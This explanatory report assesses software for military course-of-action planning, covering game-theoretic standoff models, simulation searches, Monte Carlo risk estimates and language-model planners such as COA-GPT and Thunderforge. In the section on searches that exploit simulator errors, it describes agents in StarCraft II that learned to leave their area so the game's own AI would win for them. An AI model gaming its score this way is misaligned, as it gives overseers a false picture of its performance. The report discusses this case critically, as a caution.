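Fictitious play doesn't always converge with more than two players, so Ganzfried and colleagues checked the result. For each player, they held the other three plans fixed and calculated the most that player could gain by switching. After enough repetitions this error was about 0.01, on a scale where a win is worth 100. In some versions it had earlier jumped above 20 on the sixth repetition and above 25 on the thirteenth. A program that stopped at such a point would produce a poor plan, so it should report the error with its advice. A small error shows that the program has solved the expert's game well, but doesn't show that real ships behave as the expert thought.

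In a sequel, *Computing Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer DAG-Structured Stochastic Games with Persistent Imperfect Information*, Ganzfried (2020) gave each vessel a strength of 1 or 2 that the others could only infer from its moves. A move that works 20 per cent of the time against an equal works 4 per cent of the time against a vessel twice as strong and 45 per cent against one half as strong. Each pass of the algorithm took 20 to 23 minutes on one laptop core, so 25 passes took eight to ten hours. That is fast enough for a headquarters planning next week's transit, but far too slow for a crew already in a standoff unless someone has already solved a game that matches their situation.

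Ganzfried could complete the accuracy check only on a smaller version, in which a clash begins at 150. The better of two algorithms had an error of about 0.9. The average payoff was −92.8 for Blue and 9.7 for each red vessel. Since the game can end in only three ways, these payoffs imply that Blue wins about 14 per cent of games, Red wins 65 per cent, and 21 per cent end in an armed clash. An equilibrium can therefore be quite dangerous, even though each player is doing the best it can given what the others do.

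Blue's −92.8 is also barely better than a certain loss. A commander might learn more from this number than from the recommended opening move, because it is a reason to question sending one ship alone, or sending it at all.

### Testing generated plans against more responses

An expert listed the moves in the standoff by hand, but a program that writes its own plans also needs a way to write the opponent's. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (September 2026), Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues built a test for such programs called COA-Bench. Its 50 invented scenarios come from five templates, including maritime interdiction, or stopping ships at sea. *UC-PSRO* (2026) covers game-theoretic plan generation for opposing swarms and cites a U.S. Air Force solicitation, so there is some official interest in the idea.

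In COA-Bench a plan consists of an objective, assigned forces and a chain of actions, sometimes with branches. The program scores each plan as 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk. It then turns the difference between the two sides' scores into an advantage for Blue, where 0.5 means that they are even. Vidra and colleagues kept Blue's plan fixed, let Red draw several random plans, and had Red use the one with the highest score:

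| Red plans drawn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's advantage | 0.516 | 0.498 | 0.490 | 0.485 | 0.479 |

With eight draws, Blue also won a simple combat calculation in 82 per cent of the 50 scenarios, compared with 92 per cent for a single draw, a difference of five scenarios.

The direction of this result is nearly inevitable, for the same reason that the highest of eight dice usually beats one die. As the paper describes the scoring, Red's score does not depend on Blue's plan, so Red is improving its own plan rather than countering Blue's. In the frigate example, this would be like choosing between shadowing and blocking without considering which route the frigate took. A planner should still report how many responses it tried, because facing one response tests a plan much less than facing sixteen.

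Vidra and colleagues also tried a "council" of five programs, each proposing a Blue plan from a different specialism, such as intelligence or supply. Red drew four responses to each plan. Another program picked the two best plans, added measures against the strongest response to each, and chose a winner. Blue's advantage was 0.509. They compare this with 0.485 from an earlier test, but Red had eight draws in that test, so the 0.490 Blue scored against four draws is a fairer comparison. Blue's win rate was 82 per cent with or without the council. The final program chose a revised plan in 76 per cent of scenarios, but the revisions did not clearly reduce the pressure from Red. Plans get credit for mitigating risk, so a plan may have scored better for containing such measures whether or not they would work.

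The paper acknowledges that its planners were simple programs that sampled at random, that it used no language model, and that no officers judged the plans. Its most useful finding for a buyer of such software may be a bug in the generator, which stored each scenario's setting for how the situation was framed but never used it. Changing the setting therefore had no effect on the plans. A staff can test any planning tool the same way, by changing a fact that should affect the plan and seeing whether the plan changes.

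### Guessed payoffs

The payoffs are guesses, which is the most obvious objection to modelling a standoff this way. One reply is that small errors do little harm. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (Ganzfried, 2021) proves this for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If every payoff is wrong by at most some amount, a plan worked out from the wrong payoffs falls short of the best plan by at most twice that amount.

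The proof doesn't cover the standoff, which has four players. The 2019 paper suggests that putting all the red vessels under one commander would make the standoff a two-player zero-sum game, but that can't be right, since both sides lose 200 in a clash. That figure could easily be wrong by several hundred.

A second reply is to work out beforehand how the advice depends on the payoffs, and give the officer a short list of rules to apply without solving the game. In the frigate example, the rule is to take the channel if the chance of a block is below 5 ÷ (10 + L), where L is the loss from being blocked. The limit is 10 per cent when L is 40, and 5 per cent when L is 90. Ganzfried also tested a simpler idea, which was to store some solved games and use the answer to the closest one. The results were erratic. In tests on two-by-two games, the average error with 20 stored games was about twelve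 times the error with two.

Planners can also make these guesses more carefully. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes a game that the U.S. Coast Guard began using in April 2011 to schedule patrols in the port of Boston. A company of risk analysts set the value of each target, using their professional judgement of the economic damage and loss of life an attack would cause.

### Opponents who play a different game

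Equilibrium plans also assume that the opponent is rational. The Boston system relaxed this assumption by modelling an attacker who usually prefers better targets but sometimes chooses badly. Nobody knew how often real attackers would choose badly, so the researchers picked a value that did well on average across a plausible range. In simulations where crews did not carry out every patrol as planned, the resulting schedules held up better than schedules designed for a perfectly rational attacker. The Coast Guard considered the system a success, and a team of its own people playing attackers thought deterrence had improved. But boat crews received better guidance at the same time, so the effect of the software alone is unclear.

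Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, proposes another method, in which the planner assumes that the opponent behaves rationally with some probability and otherwise does whatever hurts the planner most. In the frigate example, if the patrol ship's captain always blocks, the equilibrium plan of using the channel one time in four is worth −6.25 on average. Always taking the outer route is worth 5 whatever the captain does, which is as much as the frigate could expect if both sides played the equilibrium. Under Ganzfried's method, the frigate takes the outer route whenever the chance that the captain always blocks is above 10 per cent.

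Ganzfried adds that an "irrational" opponent may have a different picture of the situation. A frigate might speed up to clear the channel sooner, and the patrol ship's captain might mistake this for the start of an attack. Hypergames are models that give each player its own version of the game, and *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) notes that some players may not know that others are playing. The pilot of the airliner that Vincennes shot down was probably such a player. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) extends the subject to beliefs about other players' beliefs.

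One result of this work is that two sides can misread each other and still each do what the other expects, so neither has a reason to correct its mistake. For a commander, a standoff that goes as the model predicted is therefore weak evidence that the model is right about what the other side wants.

### Two equilibria and one collision

A game can also have several equilibria. Ganzfried's example is Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 0 each, and if neither does, they get −10 each. In two of the equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives straight on. In the third, each swerves 90 per cent of the time. If each driver follows software that recommends the equilibrium favouring that driver, both drive straight on and crash.

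This is not a problem in some games. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that when a defender guards targets against an attacker, the two can follow plans from different equilibria and the result is still an equilibrium. Patrolling a port may fit that description, but a standoff is more like Chicken. Collision regulations settle which ship gives way in ordinary traffic, but in disputed waters that may be exactly what the two sides are contesting. The 2019 program finds one equilibrium and doesn't search for others, so a commander should ask whether its plan works only if the other side backs down.

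### Explaining the advice to the commander

In Boston, users asked why the schedule sent patrols to one area so often. That area's value was about ten times that of the areas that patrols rarely visited. Users also suspected a fault because no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. But a program that draws 60 start times at random from 24 hours will miss about two of the hours on average. The researchers eventually wrote a briefing on probability for the people who had to trust the schedule.

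The useful advice for the frigate would fit in a few lines. The outer route is better unless the chance of a block is below 10 per cent, a figure that assumes the loss from being blocked is four times the gain from a clear passage. The program covered shadowing and blocking, but not a second patrol ship or fishing boats in the channel.

The last line is the hardest to write, because a program cannot list responses that nobody gave it. In the 2019 standoff, the red vessels never coordinate, though real ones may well share a commander, and the paper does not describe turning back as a Blue move. Leaving out what an opponent can do may lead to worse plans. Černý and colleagues found that underestimating the other side's capabilities sometimes made routes significantly worse. A red cell could spend its limited time looking for responses missing from the program's list and let the program work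 through the rest.

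## Simulating thousands of plans before choosing one

The payoffs in the South China Sea standoff came from one expert's judgement. A planning program can instead estimate a plan's results by simulating it. The program moves the units, calculates the outcome of any fighting and records the losses. If each simulation is quick enough, the program can try thousands of plans and use the results to decide which ones to try next.

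*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of this kind built by researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. It advises a battalion of up to 16 platoons, in tanks and armoured infantry vehicles, on where to place each platoon before an enemy attack. The program is for land combat, but the paper includes the scoring formula and loss tables, so readers can check where the numbers come from.

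### Placing platoons on a Swedish peninsula

In the test scenario, 16 Red platoons advance west across Rådmansö, near the town of Norrtälje, and Blue tries to stop them. The researchers reduced the map to 14 "boxes", which are places where a fight could happen, joined by roads. A plan is a list of which box each Blue platoon goes to. Ten platoons have about 289 billion possible plans, so the program searches among them:

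1. It starts with 256 plans, spread evenly across the possibilities by a statistical sampling method.
2. It simulates each plan and ranks the results.
3. It makes new plans, mostly from the better ones. About 40 per cent of the time it moves one platoon, usually to a nearby box. Otherwise it nearly always combines two plans, taking each platoon's box from one or the other at random.
4. It simulates each new plan, adds it to the list and drops the worst plan.
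5. It stops when 17 rounds in a row have put nothing new among the best 40.

With ten platoons, the search simulates about 4,500 plans.

In each simulation, Blue's platoons drive to their boxes at 30 kilometres an hour and wait. Red's platoons follow fixed routes that the researchers took from a 2003 demonstration. When the two sides meet, tables from the U.S. Army's school at Fort Leavenworth give each side's percentage losses, depending on the two sides' relative strength and how well each has prepared. The program repeats this calculation until one side falls to 30 per cent of its strength, which counts as elimination.

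If Blue wins a fight, the program tries up to 40 random redeployments for each surviving platoon and follows the best one. A plan's score therefore includes what the survivors could do next. During a real battle, the staff would enter the current positions and run the search again. Schubert and colleagues leave open whether earlier results could speed up the new search.

The final score is:

$$X = 1.1\,R - 0.2\,B$$

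$R$ is the combat strength Red has left, $B$ is the strength Blue has left, and the lowest score is best. Schubert and colleagues' first aim was to limit Red's breakthrough, their second was to limit Blue's losses, and their third was to maximise Red's losses. Because Red's losses are the strength it no longer has, the third aim only raises the weight on $R$ from 1 to 1.1. With these weights, the program would sacrifice five platoons' worth of Blue strength to stop one equally strong Red platoon, a trade that a commander who needs the battalion again the next day might reject.

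Blue needed seven platoons to stop Red. With seven, only two of the 51 groups of similar plans contained a winning one. The best plan sent one infantry platoon to delay Red in box 8 and five to box 12 for the decisive fight. With ten platoons, many more plans won, and a search took about seven and a half minutes on twelve processor cores.

Going by the values in the tables, those seven platoons had less than 60 per cent of Red's strength. They probably won partly because Red's platoons split up over several roads and never changed route to avoid a fight. A red cell would immediately object to Red behaving this way. The simulation also ignores terrain and weather.

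The program groups similar plans and can show the best of each group, which helps meet the doctrinal test that options really differ. Schubert and colleagues worry that a commander who sees only one plan can do little but accept or reject it, and may eventually ignore the system.

### Monte Carlo simulation and the worst tenth

The error bars on the Swedish charts show how much the answer varied when the researchers repeated the search. The estimates leave out luck in battle, because the loss tables give the same result for the same fight every time.

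Monte Carlo simulation accounts for chance by running the same plan many times. In each run, the program draws a random value for everything uncertain, such as whether a radar detects a missile, using probabilities that the modellers have chosen, and records the result. After 1,000 runs, a planner can see the usual result and how bad the unusual ones are.

In an invented example, a commander has to get ten supply ships to an island. Plan A sends them together by the direct route. Plan B sends three groups by a longer route, closer to friendly aircraft. The table gives the share of runs that end with each number of ships arriving:

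| Ships that arrive | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 0% |
| 9 | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | 0% | 40% |
| 6 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% |
| Average | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Average in the worst tenth of runs | 2 | 6 |

Plan A gets more ships through on average, and usually all of them, but in the worst tenth of runs a submarine finds the convoy and only two arrive. Plan B loses between one and four ships in every run. If the island needs nine shiploads, Plan A succeeds in 90 per cent of runs and Plan B in 50 per cent. If five are enough for the island to hold out until the next convoy, Plan B always succeeds and Plan A fails one time in ten.

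A commander could also weight the worst tenth by $k$ and the average by $1-k$. Plan A then scores $9 - 7k$ and Plan B scores $8.3 - 2.3k$, so Plan B is better when $k$ is above about 0.15. The weight $k$ expresses how much risk the commander will accept, so the simulation can't supply it.

A program that reports only averages would recommend Plan A and give no sign of the submarine. The planner in *IFPV* (2026) has this weakness because its simulation returns only the expected success, loss and time for each route.

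An average can also hide poor results in one kind of mission. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained programs to plan air strikes in a commercial wargame simulator. A mission broke a limit if it lost a crewed aircraft, brought one back with less than 15 per cent of its fuel, or entered closed airspace. The program trained only to maximise its score achieved the highest score, but broke a limit in 44 per cent of test missions. Its score ignored the fuel minimum and the closed airspace, so training did not directly discourage it from breaking those limits. Another program could keep its average rate within the permitted 5 per cent and still break limits at almost four times that rate in one of the five scenarios. The researchers' method stayed within 5 per cent in every scenario.

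The number of runs a planner needs depends on how small a risk the commander wants to rule out. If a plan broke a limit 5 per cent of the time, the chance of 59 runs in a row without a breach would be $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5 per cent. Bagci and colleagues therefore set a minimum of 59 runs, all without a breach, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is no more than 5 per cent. Showing that it is no more than 1 per cent takes 299 such runs.

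### Two naval designs on paper

Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids*, studied how the U.S. Navy could use simulations like these. The study, from the Naval Postgraduate School, calls them automated wargaming. (Appleget, Kline and Burks, also of the school, would dispute the name, since they define wargames by the human decisions in them.) Johnson and colleagues identified three uses:

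- In table-top wargames, software could judge the results of moves or play the enemy.
- In operational planning, it could develop, test and compare plans for a headquarters.
- In tactical decisions, it could keep testing options for forces already on a mission.

They present designs only for the planning and tactical tools. Both were concepts, not working systems.

The planning tool, the Strategic Operational Decision Aid (SODA), was intended for U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, which had recently run wargames with hexagonal map boards and dice. Planners would enter the commander's intent and an assessment of the enemy. Software agents playing Blue and Red would fight out each plan, and SODA would recommend the one with the highest weighted score. Planners could then change the weights and score the plans again. The requirements call for results in minutes, but Johnson and colleagues write, "This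 tool does not exist today." Building capable agents was itself difficult. Two years later, *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) reported that agents trained by trial and error often did poorly in larger combat simulations and had yet to outperform human or scripted players.

Students at the school designed the tactical tool, the Wargaming Real-time Artificial Intelligence Decision Aid (WRAID). Some of its reliability requirements still have "XX" in place of a number. In the example scenario, a landing ship must land Marines with anti-ship missiles on an island at night, undetected. A destroyer protects the ship from a distance and must then defend another force with no time to rearm.

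Johnson and colleagues compare traditional planning with WRAID in what they call a hypothetical walkthrough. Under traditional planning, a late report of a submarine forces the commander to abort. With WRAID, the software has already tested that possibility and offers five plans. Nobody ran the software, so the walkthrough explains the idea but is not evidence that it works. It also leaves out the scenario's question about how many missiles the destroyer should keep for its next mission.

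The Navy has working simulators. In one, the Naval Simulation System, an analyst sets the number of Monte Carlo runs and chooses from more than 100 measures of the result. Its simulated commanders can act on a mistaken picture of events, so it could in principle represent an error like the one on Vincennes. *Naval Simulation System*, a leaflet from the company SPA, lists sensors, communications, supplies and damage among the things the system models, but gives no figures on the system's accuracy.

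Speed is a problem for some of the other simulators. Johnson and colleagues report that two that the Navy uses for training run at most five times faster than real time. At that rate, a 12-hour landing takes 2.4 hours to simulate, and 100 runs on a single copy of the simulator take ten days.

Indo-Pacific Command has since tried newer tools. Defense One (2025) reported that the command was about to use Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme that includes simulation, to assess courses of action in an exercise. In U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Joint Warfighter Experiment 2025* (2025), officials say that AI tools helped generate courses of action faster in a trial with allies. Neither account shows whether the estimates of the plans' effects were accurate.

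### From platoons to ships

The Swedish method would need large changes to work at sea. Roads force platoons through a few places, so 14 boxes can cover the likely fights. Ships can go around such places and fire missiles at each other from far outside any box, so detecting the enemy first may matter more than having more units.

Losses also work differently at sea. A platoon that loses 20 per cent of its strength fights on with the rest, but a fleet cannot lose a fifth of a frigate. If two frigates each have an independent 10 per cent chance of sinking, the average loss is 0.2 ships, but the chance of losing neither is 81 per cent, one 18 per cent and both 1 per cent. With so few ships, a commander needs to see the chance of each outcome as well as the average.

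The Swedish score does not include ammunition, which may determine whether the destroyer can carry out its next mission. A poor starting position is also a bigger disadvantage at sea, because a ship may need days to move, while platoons on a peninsula can reach another box fairly quickly after a fight.

### Checking a simulation against real events

Philip Costello, a Navy engineer quoted by the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), said that modelling gives a wargame "hard data" on what will most likely happen. But the results can seem more reliable than they are. Suppose a destroyer fires two interceptors at each of four incoming missiles, and planners assume that each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of a hit. The chance of stopping all four missiles is then 69 per cent, and 10,000 Monte Carlo runs would estimate it to within about one percentage point. If the true chance of a hit is 0.5, the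 chance of stopping all four is only 32 per cent, and more runs using the 0.7 figure would not correct the error.

Inputs also go out of date. The table of advance rates in the Swedish method has a column for horse cavalry, so some of the history behind it is very old. A naval model needs new data whenever either side changes a missile, a radar or its tactics. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk of the U.S. Naval War College argue that the people who own the systems and write the tactics should do this work, and that wargame organisers cannot be the only ones who validate a model.

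The physical parts of a model are easier to check than the parts that predict human decisions. A navy can measure at sea how far away a radar detects a ship, but it has no similar way to measure how an enemy captain will react to losing a ship. Compton and colleagues ran Global 21, a nine-day wargame for the U.S. Pacific Fleet with more than 700 participants. They used simulation to help decide when forces found and tracked some of the surface ships, because physics largely determines this.

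Even this limited use needed more computers, space and specialist staff. Compton and colleagues think the extra resources are worthwhile when a game depends on results that human judges cannot credibly produce. They also warn against using models without people who can question the results.

Analysts can test a model of a whole operation against an exercise or past battle that they did not use to build it. They enter the starting positions and compare the actual result with the spread of results the model predicts. One match proves little, but over 20 exercises about two results should fall in the worst tenth of the model's predictions. If six do, the model is probably too optimistic, because six or more would fall there only about 1 per cent of the time if the model were accurate.

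Schubert and colleagues do not report checking their method against an exercise or a battle. Exercises are imperfect evidence because umpires decide many of the hits, but there have been too few missile battles at sea to use as evidence instead.

A model may also be reliable for one purpose but not another. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), by a U.S. Army researcher, describes a planning simulator, still in development, in which a squad moves in fixed formations and cannot yet send scouts ahead or use drones. A leader might reasonably use it to estimate how long a march will take, but should be more careful with its estimate of who wins.

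### Searches that find the simulator's mistakes

Every simulator has errors, and a search through thousands of plans tends to find the errors that raise a plan's score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes researchers who wanted software agents to learn to command troops in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents instead learned to leave the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and won the battles for them, which earned the agents a high score.

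The Swedish loss table contains an error that a search could exploit in the same way. In one round of fighting, a prepared defender with twice the attacker's strength loses 10 per cent of its force, and the attacker loses 65 per cent. With three times the attacker's strength, the defender still loses 10 per cent, but the attacker loses only 30. If the fight continues until the attacker is eliminated, the defender loses roughly 12 per cent in the first case and 19 per cent in the second. The program could therefore improve its score by keeping a platoon out of the fight.

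The 65 is probably a mistake, since the table gives losses of 20 per cent on each side for an attack at half the defender's strength. The published results don't show whether the search took advantage of it.

One precaution is to limit what the search may change. *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* (Schwartz, O'Neill and colleagues, 2020) describes an Army prototype that repeatedly alters a plan and simulates it, but considers only changes that make sense under doctrine. The main purpose of this limit was to save computing time, but it should also rule out some absurd plans, along with any good ones that doctrine doesn't cover.

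A search can overrate a plan because of luck, even when the simulator is accurate. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a 60 per cent chance of success, and the program runs each one 100 times. By chance, the top-scoring plan will appear to succeed about 75 per cent of the time. Running that plan again with new random draws would bring the estimate back to about 60 per cent. New draws would not expose an error in the simulator, so a staff should also try the plan in a different model, or ask an experienced officer to explain why it works.

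### What to show with an estimate

A commander needs the spread of results, the main assumptions, and the conditions in which somebody has checked the model. For Plan A in the convoy example, a staff could write:

- Nine of the ten ships arrive on average, but only two in the worst tenth of 1,000 runs.
- This assumes a 10 per cent chance that a submarine finds the convoy. If the chance is above 19 per cent and Plan B's results stay the same, Plan B is better on average too.
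- The model's detection ranges matched trials in calm water last spring. Nobody has checked them in tonight's sea state.

With this short list, the commander can ask the intelligence staff about the submarine, send an aircraft to search the route first, or choose Plan B. Corbett writes that the Army's command systems lack an effective way to display uncertainty, but a staff can put a list like this in any briefing.

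A recommendation to do nothing also needs an explanation. Bagci and colleagues point out that a program that always stands down has a perfect safety record, whether no acceptable plan exists or the program failed to find one. The staff should therefore report how many plans were tested and which limit the best rejected plan would have broken.

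## Language models that draft plans: COA-GPT and its successors

Before the Swedish planner could search, people had to reduce the map to 14 boxes and each plan to a list of platoons. A language model can instead start from the mission in ordinary words, a description of the terrain and a list of units. COA-GPT, a planner from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, works this way and drafts a course of action within seconds. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, described its design and tested it in a computer game.

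### From a mission statement to orders

Goecks and Waytowich used two OpenAI models without retraining them: GPT-4-Turbo for text, and GPT-4-Vision when they added a picture of the map. Everything specific to the task went into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Planning then takes six steps:

1. A standing prompt gives the model the role of a commander's assistant and lists the two orders it may use. A unit can move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack one particular enemy unit. Every friendly unit must get an order.
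2. The same prompt supplies excerpts from doctrine.
3. The user adds the mission, the terrain, and the type and position of every friendly and enemy unit.
4. The model drafts one or more plans, each with a name, a summary of the strategy and an order for each unit. Software draws the plan on a map.
5. The user picks a plan and asks for changes in ordinary words, and the model rewrites it.
6. Once the user approves the plan, software converts the orders into game commands, simulates the battle several times, and reports the score and the losses.

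The doctrine is five sentences long. It lists six forms of manoeuvre (such as envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks, but doesn't explain when to use any of them. The model had to rely on its earlier training to determine that.

Naval staffs wargame their options before the commander decides, but a COA-GPT user approves a plan from its summary and picture and sees the estimated losses afterwards. The design doesn't require this order, so a staff could simulate every draft first and show the commander the results alongside the plans.

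### The 2024 experiment

The test used a version of StarCraft II that Army researchers had modified to resemble a land battle. Sixteen friendly units, mostly tanks, had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy units. One aviation unit patrolled a set route, while the others stayed in fixed positions and fired at anything in range.

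Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with a human expert and with programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error. The best of those programs had started from a single human demonstration and practised in 112,000 simulated battles. For each version of COA-GPT, the researchers generated five plans and simulated each one ten times, for a total of 50 runs. The game is almost deterministic, so most of the variation came from differences among the five plans, and the effective sample for judging how well the model plans is closer to five than 50.

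With text alone and no human corrections, COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the trained programs. The version that also received a picture of the map only matched them. Two rounds of human corrections raised the average score and narrowed the spread of scores, and the best version scored 3.4 per cent below the human expert.

The user gave the same two corrections for every plan. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's. The second was to send only the scout to one of the bridges and split everything else into two groups that would attack the enemy artillery. Together, these corrections assigned all 16 units, so the final score is mostly evidence that the model could turn a person's plan into detailed orders. That is useful, but the score without corrections is better evidence of how well the model plans.

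COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the human expert or the trained programs, even after the corrections, while destroying about as many enemy units as the programs did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that it lost more units because it gave each one a single order at the start, while the others could adjust throughout the battle.

The scoring formula helps explain how a plan could lose so many units and still score well. It awarded 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and deducted 10 for each friendly unit lost or each retreat over a bridge. A unit that crossed, destroyed one enemy unit and was then lost earned 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 points, while a unit that stayed safely on the near bank earned nothing. A navy with six frigates would want a much larger penalty for losses. As described in the paper, the formula gave no points for seizing the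 objective.

The scenario was also easy because the model received the exact position of every enemy unit, whereas a fleet commander often has to find the enemy before planning an attack. The two OpenAI models are several generations old, and a current model might plan much better. But a test against a passive enemy in known positions would not show whether it could cope with a real enemy.

### Project Convergence

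In July 2026 the Army Research Laboratory took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California. The laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a new interface that lets leaders at several levels direct the software by drawing on a shared map. Researchers can also now swap parts of the system to test new AI components without rebuilding the rest.

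Amar Marathe, who manages the program, considers communicating intent clearly to machines across a team of soldiers in different places a major difficulty. Drawing should help with part of this, because a line on a map shows a single route, while "go around the north side" could mean several. The commander still has to put into words how many losses would be acceptable to follow that route, since a line cannot show this.

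The laboratory published its account while the exercise was still running, and gave no figures for planning time, errors or the quality of the plans. It hopes to cut planning from "days or hours to seconds". The model takes seconds to draft a plan, but checking it takes longer. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each of 16 orders needs eight minutes to check one plan and 40 minutes to check five.

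### Thunderforge and the 36 per cent claim

A larger project, Thunderforge, serves the headquarters that direct American forces in the Pacific and in Europe. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit chose the San Francisco company Scale AI to lead it, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025), staff officers spend hundreds of hours collecting data on matters such as unit readiness, port capacity and ammunition from systems that don't work together. Thunderforge is supposed to help collect this data, draft plans, and run wargames of the alternatives.

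Defense One (2025) reported that the official list of uses includes "theater-wide resource allocation", so the project covers all three jobs that planning software can do. Scale AI's *Thunderforge AI for American Defense* explains that Anduril is connecting its own modelling and simulation software to Scale AI's language model. This is sounder than having a language model estimate losses unaided, provided that somebody has checked the simulation.

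Bob Stephenson, the Pacific command's director of requirements and resources, said in May 2025 that the command was already using a language model to assess courses of action. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), he called such models "a stepping stone to agentic warfare" and said he hoped they would eventually help the command understand how a fight was going.

The most specific claim about the results comes from the vendor, Scale AI, which offers to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%" in an advertisement for its e-book *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. A news summary, *Media Monitor* (2026), attributes to Breaking Defense the narrower finding that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster and that their work was at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis is only one step of planning,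 so if it takes 30 per cent of the total time, cutting that by 36 per cent shortens the whole process by about 11 per cent.

Even "36 per cent faster" is ambiguous. It could mean that a team took 36 per cent less time, or that it did 36 per cent more work per hour, which would save only about 26 per cent of its time. The summary attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization" but does not name it or describe the teams, the task or how judges compared quality. A commander would need all of these details to decide how many planners to keep.

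The same summary includes a potentially more important claim, that agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, when specialists would need weeks. A staff could then simulate plans that it would otherwise have judged by discussion alone. But someone would still have to check the scenario for errors, such as a wrong missile range.

### Two students against a staff of fourteen

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a smaller test of the same planning step in much more detail. At the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College, 14 students analysed a mission by the usual methods while two others used language models. The larger group took about five hours, or roughly 70 hours of labour. The pair took two hours, or 4 hours of labour, including an hour setting up the software.

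The pair divided the work among several agents. An agent is a language model set up to perform a series of steps, often using other software. One agent extracted tasks, limits and risks from the orders, another studied the enemy and the terrain, and a third combined their work. A fourth turned the results into a briefing without seeing the original orders, so it could not correct the earlier agents' mistakes.

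Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent when they excluded the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. They found the written mission and problem statements clearer than the students' versions. Their scale measures how closely the AI briefing matched the students' briefing, so an AI briefing would also lose marks for including something useful that the students had missed.

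The AI briefing also lacked risk assessments, although the first agent was supposed to identify risks. Weist and Kepley attribute such gaps to the instructions they gave the agents. A reader can overlook a missing section more easily than a false sentence, particularly in a well-written briefing. Weist and Kepley also acknowledge the concern that a coherent text can hide disagreements over priorities that a human staff would have debated.

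### Options that arrive without a request

COA-GPT starts planning only after a commander describes a mission, whereas Agent Network, which the Pentagon unveiled on 25 June 2026 according to MeriTalk, is meant to look for occasions to act. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The officials say the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously. They also promise rigorous testing but give no results.

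The project builds on Palantir's command and control software, which also underlies the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a Maven user can pick a target that the software has detected and compare the available strike assets by measures such as time to strike. That comparison helps with allocation, but it starts after the software has labelled something a target. A commander who receives only finished options also can't reject or improve an option that the agents never raised. It would help to see how many developments the agents set aside, and why.

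Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports a theoretical objection by Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Sikka argues that if a task needs more operations than the model performs in its whole answer, the model cannot reliably solve it and may give a false answer. This is a good reason not to ask for an optimal assignment of 400 weapons in one short reply. The objection has less force against a sensibly designed agent, which could work for longer or pass the calculation to an optimisation program.

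Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, told Defense One that agents had done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he worried about confident agents running without records or a responsible human. A defence security official expected it to be nearly impossible to govern all the agents that offices are now building. Army intelligence adviser Paul Damchik was more sceptical about what the tools can do. He praised automated target recognition but said that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). He was not talking about planning, but Agent Network's options depend on intelligence analysis.

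### Fuel, launchers and a missing model

In Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026), Stephenson said that the Pacific command was trying to build agents to handle, at scale, the connected questions that arise when a headquarters sends a ship to launch a missile. The headquarters has to ask whether the ship has enough fuel to get there, whether it will need refuelling on return, how it will reload, and whether the launcher and the weapon are working.

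Even a small error rate matters when the agents have many questions to answer. With five questions for each of 20 ships, they have to get 100 answers right. If each answer is 99 per cent reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only about 37 per cent. The plan should therefore show which answers came directly from a ship's latest report and which the agents inferred, so that the staff can check the inferred ones first.

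The command has also had to plan for losing access to a model. In early 2026, more than a year after the command integrated AI throughout its headquarters, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. Stephenson said the command had already been working on becoming "model-neutral" and was now moving faster. A command that changes models also has to repeat its tests, because a new model may write a different plan from the same prompt.

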